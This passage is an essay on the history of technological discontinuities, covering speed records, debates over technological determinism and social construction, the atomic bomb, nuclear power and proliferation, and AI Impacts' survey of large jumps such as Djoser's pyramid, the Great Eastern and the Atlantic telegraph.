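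Relativity had ruled out infinite speed since 1905. In *STINE*, a message to an online discussion list, Broderick (1997) asked how much energy a ship would need to reach even 99.99 per cent of the speed of light. A 100-ton ship would need about 150 million megatons, as much as ten million Castle Bravo explosions. (Broderick's figure of 220 million megatons is too high.) His main objection was that Stine had drawn one line through four or five separate histories. The horse, the train and the rocket had different limits, and the success of one did not make the next more likely.

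The crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 miles an hour on the way back from the Moon in May 1969, about 1/27,000 of the speed of light. Nobody had gone faster by 1982.

Aircraft speeds levelled off too. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967, and the SR-71 set the jet record of 2,193 miles an hour in 1976. Forecasters still kept extending the curve. Romberg, of the aircraft maker Boeing, had thought supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul passengers. In the early 1970s the industry journal *Aerospace* looked forward to airliners three times as fast as Concorde and, much later, rocket-powered ones. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared eight forecasting models when the jet record was already eight years old.

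Physical limits made faster flight expensive long before they made it impossible. Ayres notes that near the speed of sound the power an aircraft needs rises much faster than its speed. Faster aircraft also get hotter. At high altitude, air stopped by an aircraft's nose reaches about 120°C at twice the speed of sound, 330°C at three times and roughly 1,500°C at six times. Aluminium softens well below 330°C, so faster aircraft need more expensive metals. The X-15 and the SR-71 show that engineers could solve such problems when a government was willing to pay.

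Few other customers were willing. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners, and Ayres reports that its service lost money despite high fares and large subsidies for building the aircraft. Its sonic boom was another obstacle, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. Military demand also weakened. In 1961, President Kennedy cut back a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, partly because missiles could do its job.

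People seem to have stopped trying to set speed records for crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts found that the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, used an aircraft from 1965 and seems to have been almost unplanned. Shipping lines had once competed openly for the fastest crossing by sea.

Missile speed levelled off for a more physical reason. AI Impacts believes that modern intercontinental missiles are not much faster than the first ones. The longest ranges require speeds not far below about 7,900 metres per second, at which a missile would go into orbit instead of coming back down.

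Airlines, meanwhile, were increasing the output of their aircraft, which Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measured as speed multiplied by passenger capacity. They found that as output rose, the operating cost per passenger-mile fell with every new generation of airliner. Concorde carried about 100 people at 1,350 miles an hour, or 135,000 passenger-miles an hour. A Boeing 747 of the same period flew at only 560 miles an hour but carried about 360 people, for an output of about 200,000.

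## 1954–1995: what societies did with the same physics

Airlines in the 1970s could buy speed or capacity, and nearly all bought capacity. Nuclear energy gave governments and companies more options. In 1954, the United States exploded the Castle Bravo bomb and commissioned the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, and the Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid. All three depended on fission, but it changed weapons, submarines and electricity supply by very different amounts.

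Over the next four decades, historians and sociologists argued about how much choice a society has over its technology. One answer is that physics limits what people can build, and societies choose among the technologies it allows.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path of its own and that the technology of an age shapes its society. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended a qualified version of both claims in *Do Machines Make History?*. Starting from Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill, he argued that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. In his view, no society could reach hydroelectric power before it had mastered steam, or nuclear power before it had lived with electricity.

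He gave two reasons for a fixed order. Engineers can't build what nobody understands, and they need industries able to make the parts. A steam engine requires some knowledge of steam and iron cylinders cast with reasonable accuracy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting a piston to such a cylinder. Hero of Alexandria had described a small steam device in antiquity, when no industry could have turned it into a useful engine.

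As evidence, Heilbroner pointed out that several people often make the same invention at about the same time, and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He also thought technology rarely leaps, since nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700 and the history of production showed "a fairly smooth and continuous profile". He offered these points as grounds for further research, not as proof.

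If this argument is right, discontinuities should be rare. The atomic bomb is an awkward case for it, although Heilbroner limited his claim to the technology of production and excluded war. One can accept the physical explanation of the bomb without accepting technological determinism. The energy in uranium could have determined the size of the jump even if nothing obliged any government to build the bomb.

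Heilbroner himself gave society a large role. French manufacturers were the first to introduce interchangeable parts, and the English did so independently, but the system did not spread in either country because governments took little interest and there was little market incentive. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner recommended "soft determinism", a term from the philosopher William James, in which machines strongly influence how people organise work but do not determine their politics.

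### The social construction of technology

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) proposed a different approach, now known as the social construction of technology. A researcher first identifies the groups with an interest in a device and asks what each takes it to be. Pinch and Bijker called the differences between these views "interpretative flexibility". The researcher then traces how the disagreement ends and one design becomes standard, a process Pinch and Bijker called closure or stabilisation.

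Their main example was the bicycle. On the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so the wheel's size limited the speed:

distance per turn of the pedals = 3.14 × 56 inches = 176 inches, or about 4.5 metres

speed at 80 turns a minute = 4.5 × 80 = 360 metres a minute, or about 21 kilometres an hour

Geometry fixed how the size of a bicycle's wheel affected its speed, but it did not determine whether riders valued speed over safety. Young, athletic men wanted speed, so makers gave them larger wheels, such as the 56-inch one on the Rudge Ordinary of 1892. Women and older men worried more that a stone in the road could throw them over the handlebars. For them, other makers lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back, which led to machines such as the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879.

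The air-filled tyre shows a limit to the argument. Its inventor meant it to reduce vibration, which didn't bother racing cyclists, and they laughed at it until riders using it began winning races. Pinch and Bijker described this as a redefinition of the problem, from comfort to speed. But the new definition persuaded racers only because the tyre was faster.

The sociologist Michael Mulkay similarly objected that it is easy to show that television means different things in different societies, but much harder to show that those societies disagree about what counts as a working television. Pinch and Bijker replied that the bicycle itself had split into two designs. Nuclear weapons support both arguments. Governments disagreed about what the weapons were for, so they built different kinds in different numbers, but an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT left little room for disagreement about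 whether a bomb had worked.

Researchers using this method also explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same way, by looking for social causes, not natural ones. This is useful for a case like Ida Noddack's. In 1934, chemists and physicists ignored her correct suggestion that uranium had split, and its truth cannot explain why, because they did not know it was true. But the method is unsuitable for measuring how much nature contributed to a jump, because it excludes natural causes from the start.

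Later sociologists objected that the approach also leaves out much of society. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a review of this work, draws on organisational sociology and political economy to add the structures that influence which groups get a say. That matters for weapons because most people affected by nuclear weapons had no part in designing them, whereas a cyclist could buy a different bicycle.

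### Missile accuracy

The Scottish sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied this kind of analysis to nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He studied how American and Soviet engineers developed inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes track a missile's orientation, accelerometers measure changes in its speed, and a computer uses these measurements to work out its position. The system needs no outside signals, so an enemy can't jam it. Around 1960, American long-range missiles typically missed their targets by two kilometres or more. By the late 1980s, the best missed by about a hundred metres.

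MacKenzie's main argument, according to the synopsis of his book at Powell's, an American bookseller, is that greater accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. Someone had to want it and pay for it. A miss of two kilometres matters little when a large warhead is aimed at a city, and the US Navy designed Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, mainly to threaten cities. Greater accuracy mattered to Air Force planners who wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in hardened underground silos. Engineers who had built their careers on better gyroscopes also encouraged the demand for it.

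Aircraft navigation used the same physical principles, but airlines were generally satisfied with an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight. Once manufacturers met that standard, they competed mainly on reliability and cost, and accuracy stopped improving much. If inertial guidance naturally became more accurate over time, accuracy should have kept rising in aircraft too.

In the essay collection *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) added that a trend can persist partly because people believe in it. Engineers who expect a certain rate of improvement plan for it, and investors fund it. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip, as a partial example. He did not think belief was enough, because many confident predictions have failed because of physical and social obstacles.

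Both superpowers made their missiles more accurate, but they were watching each other and aiming at similar targets. Their similar choices are therefore poor evidence of a natural path that an isolated society would also have followed. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) places MacKenzie's book in the 1990s disputes between scientific realists and social critics of science. A realist can accept most of MacKenzie's argument, because it depends much more on budgets and targets than on doubts about physics.

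The gains in accuracy were also large enough to rival the bomb's jump on one metric. Because the reach of a blast grows only with the cube root of its energy, a missile that misses by a twentieth as much can do the same job with far less energy:

reduction in miss distance = 2,000 metres ÷ 100 metres = 20 times

reduction in energy needed = 20³ = 8,000 times

Fat Man, by comparison, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that choices about money and targets can produce enormous progress. But that progress took about thirty years and many generations of equipment, so nobody would have seen a single jump.

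### Unwritten skills and "uninventing" the bomb

Physicists have published enough about nuclear weapons that the basic designs are no longer secret. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether this published knowledge is enough to build one. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, since most people who can do it could not write instructions that would teach somebody else. If weapons design depended on such skills, and nobody practised them for about two generations, future engineers would have to reinvent the bomb.

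The early history of Los Alamos supports them. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother joining, because designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The staff had to learn to cast plutonium, mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off the whole explosive shell almost simultaneously. In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists concluded that technological skill was just as important as nuclear physics.

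The physicists had been much better at estimating the bomb's power than the work needed to build it. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, had argued that a fission weapon would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one. Physicists correctly calculated, without needing any practice in making bombs, that it would be at least a thousand times as powerful.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By the 1980s, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the test result was within 25 per cent of it. A newcomer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but could not. The interviewees had a reason to stress these difficulties, because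 some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. The interviewees also worked mainly on compact modern weapons, which leave much less room for error than a heavy, simple bomb.

The Soviet and British programmes are harder to dismiss because both began by trying to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, but its programme still took five years. Britain also had less money for producing plutonium, and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff, so missing skills don't account for all of the delay.

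MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged some evidence against their argument. After the United States, each country's first test seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if only people who had already built bombs had the necessary skill. Engineers can acquire some of it from civilian reactors or conventional weapons, and later teams also know that a bomb is possible. The sociologists therefore claimed only that people could uninvent nuclear weapons in a "qualified" sense. Even then, losing the skill would delay the next bomb but not reduce the energy available to it.

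More recent writers tend to treat skill as one requirement among several. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium, specialists, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states found their workforce if they did not recruit former Soviet weapons designers.

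The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its laboratories have had to pass on skills without the tests through which they were learned. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied weapons scientists, described experienced designers training successors on simulations, and teams worrying that even a new glue might stop an old weapon from working. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the 1995 argument to disarmament. He argues that governments would have to take apart the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that supports the weapons to make disarmament hard to reverse, which seems more realistic than waiting for designers' knowledge to be lost.

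### Nuclear electricity

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. Uranium holds millions of times as much energy as the same weight of coal, but the price of electricity never fell by anything close to that factor. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano remarked that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity, and suggested that war is unusually sensitive to energy density.

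An aircraft has to carry its bomb, so the energy in each kilogram matters a great deal. A power station stays where it is, and trains can bring it coal every day. Its owner cares about the cost of the fuel and not much about its weight. Fuel is also only part of what customers pay for. Suppose that coal accounts for 40 per cent of the cost of electricity, and that a reactor costs no more to build and run than a coal furnace:

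cost with free fuel = 100 − 40 = 60 per cent of the old cost

improvement = 100 ÷ 60 = about 1.7 times

Even with free uranium, then, electricity would have been only 1.7 times as cheap. The station still needs turbines, generators, staff and power lines.

In practice, uranium isn't free and reactors cost much more than coal furnaces. They need thick shielding, and they need reliable cooling because their fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Most reactors boil water to drive a turbine, much as a coal station does, and lose about two-thirds of the heat. Delays, interest charges and changing safety rules made many American reactors more expensive still. Better management could have lowered those costs, but could not have cut the price a thousandfold.

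Countries used fission very differently, although the physics was the same everywhere. By 1990 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Austria finished building a nuclear station, but voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum and it never opened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors three years later.

Submarines did see an abrupt change. Older ones ran on batteries underwater and on diesel engines that needed air, so they had to come up often. In 1955 the *Nautilus* travelled more than 1,000 nautical miles underwater in less than four days. Its reactor needed no air and could run for years on fuel that fitted inside the hull. This energy density was very valuable in a vessel that had to carry its own fuel, though it did little to lower the price of electricity.

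### States that did not build the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. By 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi counted only nine countries whose nuclear weapons programmes had succeeded or probably succeeded. One of the nine, South Africa, had already dismantled its weapons. Canada took part in the wartime project but never built a bomb. Sweden did serious weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s, then gave it up. Japan and West Germany had large nuclear industries but no weapons programmes.

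One explanation is that the technology remained too difficult. A reader of Christiano's essay argued that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeed because enriching uranium requires unusual equipment and leaves traces that outsiders can detect in time. This describes the huge wartime plants reasonably well, but gas centrifuges much less well. A centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Operators pass the gas through many machines to enrich it further. A centrifuge plant uses relatively little electricity and can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

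R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He found that many of these countries developed working centrifuges with small teams and modest resources, without relying on foreign help. He concluded that export controls cannot reliably stop a determined government, and that restraint has depended more on what governments want than most policy assumes.

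This argument is convincing for countries like Sweden and Japan, whose engineers could clearly have mastered the technology, but weaker for countries with little industry. Kemp's cases are all countries that tried to build centrifuges, and others may not have tried because they expected to fail. Libya bought centrifuge equipment abroad and still had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned its programme in 2003. Centrifuges alone also do not give a country a bomb, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of the work at Los Alamos shows.

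Technical difficulty can therefore explain why some states lacked nuclear weapons, but alliances, treaties, cost and public opinion better explain why so many capable states went without them. Kennedy's warning overestimated the number of nuclear states because it was based on how many would be able to build a bomb.

### The same inventions in different societies

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected the classic evidence against free choice in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, sunspots and the telephone. If one inventor had died in childhood, another would often have produced the same result within a few years.

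Ogburn and Thomas attributed this to culture rather than nature. They thought every large population contained enough able people, so invention depended on the stock of earlier inventions in its culture. In their view, once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was bound to combine them. Their list, like the later survey by Li and colleagues, therefore fits a social explanation at least as well as a physical one.

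Heilbroner cited S. C. Gilfillan, who in 1952 counted 21 basically different ways to fly, 20 or 30 ways to control birth and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that technology follows a definite sequence. But they could equally show that inventors find several ways to provide a result when many people want it.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of the physical explanation, because governments kept its design secret. American physicists found a workable design in 1951. In 1955, Soviet physicists tested a bomb that used a similar principle, and Britain, China and France had hydrogen bombs by 1968. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, all modern hydrogen bombs appear to use the American design or equivalents that others developed independently. Communist and capitalist governments had arrived at much the same design. However, the later teams knew that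 a workable design existed, and some may have picked up hints from spies, foreign colleagues or radioactive fallout.

First atomic tests were also fairly similar. The dates below are MacKenzie and Spinardi's, and the energies are commonly published estimates:

| Country | Start of development | First test | Energy, in thousands of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | about 20 |
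| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | about 22 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | about 25 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | about 70 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 22 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 8 to 12 |

Countries took between three and about ten years to go from starting work to testing a bomb, and many capable countries never started. The energy of the first explosion varied by less than a factor of nine, while Fat Man had exceeded the best chemical explosive by a factor of about 2,500. These results fit the idea that politics, money and skill mainly determined who built a bomb and when, while nuclear physics mainly determined how powerful it was. But the six results are not independent, because the Soviet and British teams were copying an American bomb and every later team knew how powerful a successful one had been.

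The sociologists' findings are mostly about the direction, spread and use of technology. But their evidence on skill has some bearing on the size of a jump, because a badly designed bomb releases less energy. In 1953 the new American laboratory at Livermore tested two bombs that used a compound of uranium and hydrogen instead of the usual metal. Both failed, and the first left its own steel tower standing.

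Each of those bombs released only about as much energy as 200 tons of TNT. If Fat Man had released that little energy, it would have been about 43 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT instead of 4,500 times. That would still have been a jump of about 2,800 years of progress at the earlier rate for explosives.

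## 2015–2020: a survey of past jumps and their causes

The history of the atomic bomb can show what physics and politics contributed to one technology, but not what usually causes a jump. That takes cases from many fields. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, announced a first short list, and considered superconductors the most interesting case after nuclear weapons. By April 2020 AI Impacts had expanded the list into a survey of 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. (Grace gives 37 trends at the start of her 2020 summary and 38 at the end. The detailed statistics use 38.)

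### How the researchers found and measured jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of past jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching the web for graphs with abrupt bends. For each one they investigated, they looked for a metric with records long enough to show a trend. They dropped many for lack of data, and had not finished with about fifty when AI Impacts described the method.

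For each new record, a researcher decided which earlier records formed the relevant trend and whether they followed a straight line or an exponential. The earlier rate of progress was the average rate between the first and last points of that trend. One sudden jump did not change the expected rate, but after two in a row the researchers treated the faster pace as a new trend. They then calculated how many years early each record came, as in the water pump example.

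The survey found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a century. A researcher judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust. Columbus's second voyage, for example, was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in speed across the Atlantic, but it was not judged robust because the trend consisted of only two earlier crossings. Fourteen of the 20 robust discontinuities were worth at least a century. Ten events caused all fourteen, since one event can set records on several metrics.

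Three of the ten technological jumps are the atomic bomb, the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. The other seven are less familiar as jumps.

### A pyramid, a ship, a gun and a bridge

The Step Pyramid of the Egyptian king Djoser, from about 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres high, and the previous record was 13 metres. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara*, the architect Imhotep reproduced in stone what Egyptians had built from other materials, such as mud brick. His builders changed the plan several times, stacked six flat-topped levels, and tilted the stones inward to keep the weight from breaking the monument apart.

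People had already been building with stone for thousands of years. A timeline from the World Economic Forum (2019) starts with the stone Tower of Jericho, which took about 11,000 working days to build. The main change was probably that a king could now direct far more labour to one tomb. Over about a century, the Egyptians raised the record to 146.5 metres. A pyramid of that height needs about 13 times as much stone as one of 62.5 metres with the same shape. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, although the strength of stone had not changed.

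AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts Djoser's jump at about 9,000 years, but the trend before it has only three points. The first and last, 5 metres in 10,000 BC and 13 metres in 4000 BC, set the earlier rate of progress. The last is a ziggurat at Uruk, in modern Iraq. Grace noticed that it supported a temple that looks about as tall as the ziggurat itself. If the temple is included, the record becomes 26 metres and the jump shrinks to about 1,800 years.

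The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship that the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858, had about six times the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lacks a full list of large ships, so it uses warships for the earlier trend. It finds that the *Great Eastern* jumped ahead of that trend by 416 years of progress in tonnage and 407 in weight.

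The explanation is partly physical. Wooden hulls were near their limit, and the seams of two long British frigates opened under the strain. Iron removed that limit, but that does not explain why Brunel went so far beyond it. HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, had about a quarter of the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage and was 77 years ahead of the naval trend. Brunel wanted to carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling, but too few people wanted to go. An early American voyage took in $120,000 instead of the expected $700,000.

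In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere concluded that one person who explores freely or disregards economic incentives can cause a sizeable discontinuity. He put the jump in ship length at about 40 years because nobody built a longer ship until 1899. His figure measures how long others took to catch up, not how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach that length.

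The jump almost disappears if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply until it is vertical:

tonnage = 1 ÷ ∛(c × year + d)

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. The curve becomes vertical in about 1869, and tonnage doubles each time the number of years left until then shrinks to an eighth. The warships followed this pattern quite well. The record rose from 2,175 tons in 1786, 83 years before the curve becomes vertical, to 4,116 tons in 1859, 10 years before. Measured against this curve, no warship was more than ten years early, and the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 years early.

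The curve predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so the *Great Eastern* could not have been more than 11 years early. If the curve passes through the naval record of 1855, it reaches the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage less than a month before it becomes vertical. It fits the warships well, but it predicts later ships no better than Stine's curve, which rose to infinite speed, predicted later spacecraft.

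The Paris Gun, which Germany used in 1918 to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, set an altitude record as a side effect. If air resistance is ignored, the height follows from the range and the angle of fire, here taken as 55 degrees:

height = range × tan(55°) ÷ 4 = 121 kilometres × 1.43 ÷ 4 = about 43 kilometres

AI Impacts gives the height as 42.3 kilometres and the jump as 227 years. The previous record in its data is about 17 kilometres, for a German gun of 1914. (Grace's summary gives about one mile, which must be a mistake, because the survey also includes a balloon that rose 7,280 metres in 1803.)

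The gun's shells were small, its barrels wore out quickly, and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The Germans wanted it to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun might have been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. If she is right, the gun is the strongest kind of evidence for a social explanation of a jump's size. But the survey does not estimate when gunmakers could first have built one.

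The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 between New York and New Jersey, had a main span of 3,500 feet when the record was 1,850. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a theory that the weight of a long deck helps keep it steady, so the deck can be much thinner than engineers had thought. Grace is unsure why the jump was so large, but notes that the bridge later carried more motor traffic than any other in the world. There was clearly a strong reason to cross the Hudson there. Steel cables did not suddenly double in strength in 1931, and a Japanese bridge from 1998 has a span nearly twice as long as the George Washington Bridge's.

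### The telegraph and the superconductor

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives a jump in the speed of sending 140 characters across the Atlantic of 2,085 years for the 1858 cable and 1,335 years for the 1866 cable. The first cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, which came from Queen Victoria, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). That is about ten minutes a word, but the jump was still huge because the record speed for ships had been rising by only about 0.2 knots a year.

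The second cable was about 78 times as fast as the first, but its jump was smaller when measured in years of progress at the previous rate. The first cable had raised the average rate of progress since 1841 about 120-fold, so a given gain in speed equaled fewer years of progress.

The telegraph was faster than ships because it used electric signals, which people had already been using on land since the 1840s. Like aeroplanes, it could not affect the Atlantic record until it could cross the ocean. Anyone watching telegraph lines spread over land could have expected a jump, but its date depended more on money and persistence. Cyrus Field's companies made five attempts between 1857 and 1866, and after the first cable failed he could not raise enough capital for another until 1864. The *Great Eastern*, which had failed as a passenger ship, laid the second working cable.

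Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1986 the highest such temperature rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to about 35, or 0.41 a year. A theory from 1957 had seemed to rule out anything above about 30. The compound that reached 35 came from Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who had stopped testing the usual metal alloys and turned to copper oxides. The following year another copper oxide, YBCO, reached 93:

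size of the jump = (93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 = about 140 years

A material's structure determines the temperature at which it becomes superconducting, so the YBCO jump has a clearly physical cause. People influenced its date by choosing which materials to test, but had no control over how well YBCO would work. Physical theory was no help in predicting the jump, because the accepted theory of superconductors suggested a maximum temperature only a third as high as YBCO's. In the case of fission, by contrast, atomic masses known before 1938 already implied roughly how much energy uranium would release if it split. The only warning of the YBCO jump was Bednorz and Müller's compound, about a year earlier.

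### All ten events compared

The table lists all ten events. The last two columns are an interpretation of their histories, not findings by AI Impacts.

| Event | New record ÷ old record | Size of the jump (years) | Likely cause of the size | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 4.8 | about 9,000 | a king's command of labour | none in earlier heights |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | 32 | 2,085 | electric signals crossing a distance threshold | telegraphs on land |
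| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | 6 | about 400 | Brunel's ambition, with iron hulls | the limits of wooden hulls |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | 78 | 1,335 | a much better cable | the first cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 2.5 | 227 | military demand for extreme range | calculations of a shell's path |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 4 | 351 | a distance threshold | the speed and range of aeroplanes |
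| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 1.9 | 132 | a new design theory and heavy demand | the design, before the bridge opened |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | about 2,500 | about 7,000 | nuclear energy and the critical mass | atomic masses, then fission in 1938 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | 35 | about 500 | the speed that a long range requires | the growing speed of rockets |
| YBCO, 1987 | 2.7 | 140 | the properties of copper oxides | the compound of 1986 |

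The pyramid's jump is larger than the bomb's when measured in years of earlier progress, but that figure is so large only because earlier progress had been so slow. The pyramid was less than five times as tall as the previous record. The bomb has by far the largest ratio of new record to old, followed by the telegraphs and the missile. The four jumps that depended most on someone's decision to build on an unusual scale were all sixfold or less.

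These ratios suggest that physics better explains why a few jumps are enormous than why jumps happen at all. Ten cases are too few to establish this, and ratios on different metrics are hard to compare. For example, a 2.7-fold rise in a superconductor's temperature may be a greater achievement than a sixfold rise in a ship's tonnage.

### Where jumps were common

Large robust discontinuities appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. On average they accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. The 12 trends overlap a good deal. Three measure structure height and all include Djoser's pyramid, and two measure ship size and both include the *Great Eastern*.

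Grace found the sharpest contrast between what she calls product features and everything else. A product feature is a desirable quality of a product other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities, including small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. For jumps of a century or more, the averages were 2 and 0.3.

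One likely reason is that a buyer can get an extreme value of one feature by sacrificing others. Brunel gave up profit for size, and the German army gave up accuracy for range. This fits Grace's earlier guess that progress is smoother on metrics closer to what people really want. Only three of the survey's trends measured something like overall value, and none contained a discontinuity. But those trends were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could have missed discontinuities in them.

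The eight trends in basic physics, which included the brightness of artificial light and the energy of particles in accelerators, averaged one discontinuity each, compared with 2.3 for the whole survey. Half of the eight discontinuities came from superconductors. The counts imply that explosive power by weight was one of these trends, so the low average already includes the atomic bomb.

This is evidence against a general physical explanation. If gaps and thresholds in nature usually caused jumps, trends in basic physical quantities should jump more often than trends in ships and buildings. The evidence is weaker for the largest jumps, because three of the eight physics trends had a discontinuity of at least a century, nearly the same share as in the whole survey. Physical causes can also produce jumps in products, as they did with the missile.

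Discontinuities also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. The superconductor record, for example, rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after YBCO, up from 0.41. Grace described this pattern as a quick observation that someone should check. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards than before.

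### Famous inventions without a robust jump

The survey found that some of the best-known inventions caused no robust discontinuity. AI Impacts examined penicillin's effect on syphilis, an important early use, and found no jump of even ten years' progress in American cases or deaths. Deaths began their fastest fall slightly before penicillin was in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked almost as well for patients who took it, but the treatment was terrible to go through. Penicillin's main advantage was probably that more patients were willing to take it. The result covers only syphilis, and penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections.

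Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton fibre from seeds, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. The researchers did not count this jump as robust because the earlier data are sparse and unreliable. Two obscure machines, from 1747 and 1788, appear to have made much larger jumps, but this may only mean that records of other early machines are missing. American cotton production was already rising very fast before Whitney's gin and kept the same pace afterwards, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

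The printing press had a clearer effect on the pace of progress than on any single record. The number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and then began doubling every 43 years. Book prices also fell sharply, but they had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently because paper had replaced parchment.

An invention can be important without being far ahead of its trend. The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* were far ahead of theirs but changed little.

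### Choosing the cases, metrics and curves

Grace treats the figure of 32 per cent as, at best, an upper bound on the share of technologies that make a large jump, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain one. They also needed usable records, which favours features that are easy to measure, such as height and speed. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, but that may be because older records are poor. Much of the data came from Wikipedia and similar sources that nobody had fully checked. Grace expected many small errors, but said she would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten events.

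The choice of metric matters at least as much. AI Impacts lists eight ways to measure progress in cotton gins alone, including cotton per worker, cost and injuries. The researchers excluded metrics that someone had invented to contain a jump and those that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. That still left a wide choice. The Atlantic telegraph caused two enormous jumps in the speed of a short message, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds none of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information people could send multiplied by the distance. (A note from 2023 acknowledges uncorrected errors on that page but considers the conclusion likely to be unaffected.)

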